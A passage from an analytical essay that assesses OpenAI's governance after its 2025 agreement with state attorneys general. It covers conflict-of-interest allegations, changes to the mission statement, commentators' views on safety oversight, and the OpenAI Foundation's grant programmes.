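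The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and alleges a pattern of self-dealing. Its main example is a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to look into it. The shareholdings are a serious conflict of interest. Whether the deal was improper depends on who took part in the decision and whether the price was fair, and OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

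On safety, the verdict is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams. This overstates the case, because the four teams listed closed over roughly two years, and one of them, Superalignment, closed well before the reorganisation. The paper also describes the agreement as requiring the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly, but the agreement requires the company to supply whatever the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation's directors never ask for staff, the company may not be in breach.

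OpenAI does not seem to have answered the Report Card directly. In October 2025, Taylor argued that the Foundation controls the business and that both have the same mission. At the Musk trial, he testified that the Foundation was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company "ensures safety". The company does do the research, but the Foundation is also supposed to check the company's safety decisions. It is worrying that Taylor, who chairs both boards, left this out of his description.

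### Did the mission change?

OpenAI's 2024 tax return gives its mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no mention of safety, though the removal is less dramatic than it sounds. Not For Private Gain cites a Fortune article that counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years, the latest of which removed the word "safely".

The line on the tax return only summarizes the charity's purpose, which is legally set out in its certificate of incorporation. The 2020 certificate, which 80,000 Hours quotes, already had the same main sentence, and added that the charity "may also" support efforts to develop and distribute the technology safely. The charity was therefore allowed to work on safety, but its main purpose did not mention it. The 2025 agreement kept the mission in the certificate unchanged and added a duty to put that mission first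 on safety questions. On paper, OpenAI now has a stronger safety obligation than it had under the old wording.

By 2020, the charity's purpose clause no longer included its founding documents' aim to open source the technology. This earlier change matters more to the donors of 2016 and 2017.

### Whitmer's mixed assessment

Whitmer thought the 2025 agreement was clearly better than OpenAI's plan of December 2024. He found it harder to call the agreement "a great deal compared to the status quo", because the charity had previously managed the whole business. He also considered it "just a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been".

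He thinks the greatest loss was the public's claim on AGI. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit was supposed to govern AGI for everyone's benefit, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI built AGI. Now the company can sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft's rights run until 2032. The attorneys general did not prevent this. The $25 billion commitment does not make up for that loss if AGI turns out to be worth far more.

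He also listed three signs that the arrangement was working: staff for the safety committee, a new director with real expertise in AI safety, and openness about the committee's powers and the company's progress. A year later, OpenAI had done well on one of these, since Christiano is the kind of director Whitmer hoped for. But in September 2026 there was no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the contract that sets out the committee's approval right was still secret.

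Whitmer's group welcomed the safety committee's two delays and the Foundation's choice of programme leaders, including OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for AI resilience. Its willingness to give credit makes its warnings about oversight more persuasive than those in the Report Card, which contained little praise.

### Are the goals vague again?

Short of an AI catastrophe, it is hard to say what would count as failing OpenAI's mission. Open Philanthropy's hope in 2017 that OpenAI would be a positive force had the same problem. AI could cure diseases and put millions of people out of work, and OpenAI could still argue that humanity had benefited overall. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, points out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to benefit humanity. A goal broad enough for three competitors to share gives them little guidance on what to do.

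The attorneys general improved on this by adding duties whose breach would be obvious, such as appointing a director within a year. But the company writes the yearly report, which only has to "demonstrate" progress towards the mission. The agreement doesn't specify a measure of progress or an outside auditor, so OpenAI could comply by publishing a list of achievements.

Anthropic's mission is equally broad, but its report on that mission (Anthropic, 2026) shows how OpenAI could do better. The report divides success into five parts, including that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that safety becomes a universal practice backed by law. Readers can at least see that neither has happened yet. Anthropic is still assessing its own progress, although the trust that elects most of its board adds a commentary.

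The OpenAI Foundation lists three programmes: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Some are easier to judge than others. The health programme can be judged by whether researchers use the data it pays for and whether new treatments follow. AI resilience is the closest to OpenAI's purpose and also the vaguest. The Foundation describes it as technical solutions for "maximizing AI’s benefits and minimizing its risks", which could cover almost any project involving AI.

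The third programme includes the People-First AI Fund, which also made the 2025 grants. In October 2026 it awarded another $50 million to 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The money is unrestricted, like Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, and recipients may use any company's AI products or none. They include a California legal aid group that is testing AI for taking on new clients, and a Nashville jazz workshop that plans to make its concert archive searchable. The stated aim is to help such groups explore how AI could strengthen their work, which almost any group could achieve by trying out a tool.

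Vagueness is much less of a problem here than it was in 2017. A legal aid group already has a clear job, and people can judge it by how many clients it helps. If a $307,000 grant achieves nothing, it does little other harm. Unrestricted money also protects these groups from pressure to promote OpenAI's products. It is harder to judge how much the fund contributes to the Foundation's mission. Making jazz recordings searchable is worthwhile but has little to do with whether AGI benefits all of humanity, and grants from this fund made up almost all of the Foundation's giving in 2025.
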